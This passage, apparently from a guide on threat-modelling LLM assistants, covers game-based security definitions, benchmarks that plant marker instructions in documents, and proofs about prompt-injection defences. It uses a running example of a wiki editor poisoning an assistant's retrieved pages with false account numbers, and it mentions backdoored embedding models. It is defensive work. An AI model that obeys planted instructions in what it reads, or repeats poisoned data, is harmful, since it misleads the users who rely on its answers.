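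The wiki editor can't query the Harlow assistant, but if the assistant's filter is a commercial product, the editor can buy access to it and test pages against it. The threat model should therefore record whether outsiders can query each part separately and whether error messages reveal which part refused a request.

### Formal security definitions

Some researchers have tried to replace prose threat models with the kind of definition cryptographers use. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes security as a game between an attacker and an AI system. Flags specify whether the attacker can see the model, add to its training data, add to what it reads when it answers, or query it. A rule φ determines from the question, context and answer whether the answer is acceptable, and the attacker wins by getting an answer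 that φ rejects.

Villa and colleagues first define how well the system works without an attacker. It is "p-complete" if its answers are acceptable with probability at least p. The attacker's advantage is then

Adv = Pr[attacker wins] − (1 − p)

and the system is secure to level ε if no efficient attacker has an advantage above ε. If the Harlow assistant gives a wrong account number 4% of the time anyway, and 30% of the time under attack, the advantage is 26 percentage points. An ASR of 30% on its own would blame the attacker for the assistant's ordinary mistakes.

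The game also rules out trivial wins, such as training a model to believe that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can, because these don't reveal a weakness. A prose threat model can easily skip a similar question about the wiki. If an insider changes Harlow's record and the assistant repeats it accurately, has the assistant failed? Under the definition of harm used here it has, because a number is right only if it matches the confirmed list. If the firm treated the wiki as the authority instead, the assistant would not have failed.

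This formalism describes real attackers imperfectly. Villa and colleagues accept that nobody can write φ as a program for a general assistant, although the confirmed list can serve as φ for account numbers. Their games don't cover grey-box knowledge, which the wiki editor has. The games also let the attacker choose both the question and the context, while the wiki editor controls only a few pages. A system that was secure in such a game would therefore be safe from the editor, but failing wouldn't show that the editor could break it.

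*AgentSecBench* (2026) turns similar games into tests that a computer can score. In one, the model reads either a harmless document or the same document with an added request to output a random marker. The attack succeeds if the marker appears in the answer. The attacker can't change the model's parameters, so this tests the frozen setting. It measures whether the model follows planted instructions, and wouldn't detect an attack that uses a page stating a false account number.

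*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses computer-checked proofs to compare an agent with a reference agent that has a fixed plan. It proves or refutes security for 25 example agents and shows, for instance, that a lock on an agent's actions has to come before the agent first reads untrusted text. An ordinary test could miss a lock that comes too late if none of its attacks exploited the order of events. The proofs cover only leaks through prompt injection, so they don't apply to the Harlow fraud. They also exclude agents whose model chooses every action as it goes, because those have no fixed plan to compare against.

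### Stating the scope

The final step is to state what the result covers. A small difference in wording can leave an attacker only partly covered. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) includes compromised model repositories but excludes attacks during training. That scope would cover an embedding model that someone altered on the download site, but not one whose publisher had trained a backdoor into it.

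For the wiki editor, the Harlow firm's statement could read as follows, with invented results:

> The assistant gave an unconfirmed account number in 6 of 300 trials. The attacker in these trials could add up to five wiki pages, had the embedding model's weights and knew the filter's rules, but could not edit existing pages, alter any component or query the assistant. The result covers only the four kinds of attack tested, and does not cover a malicious embedding supplier or member of staff. The firm must repeat the tests if it changes a model, the prompt template, the filter or the rules for editing the wiki.
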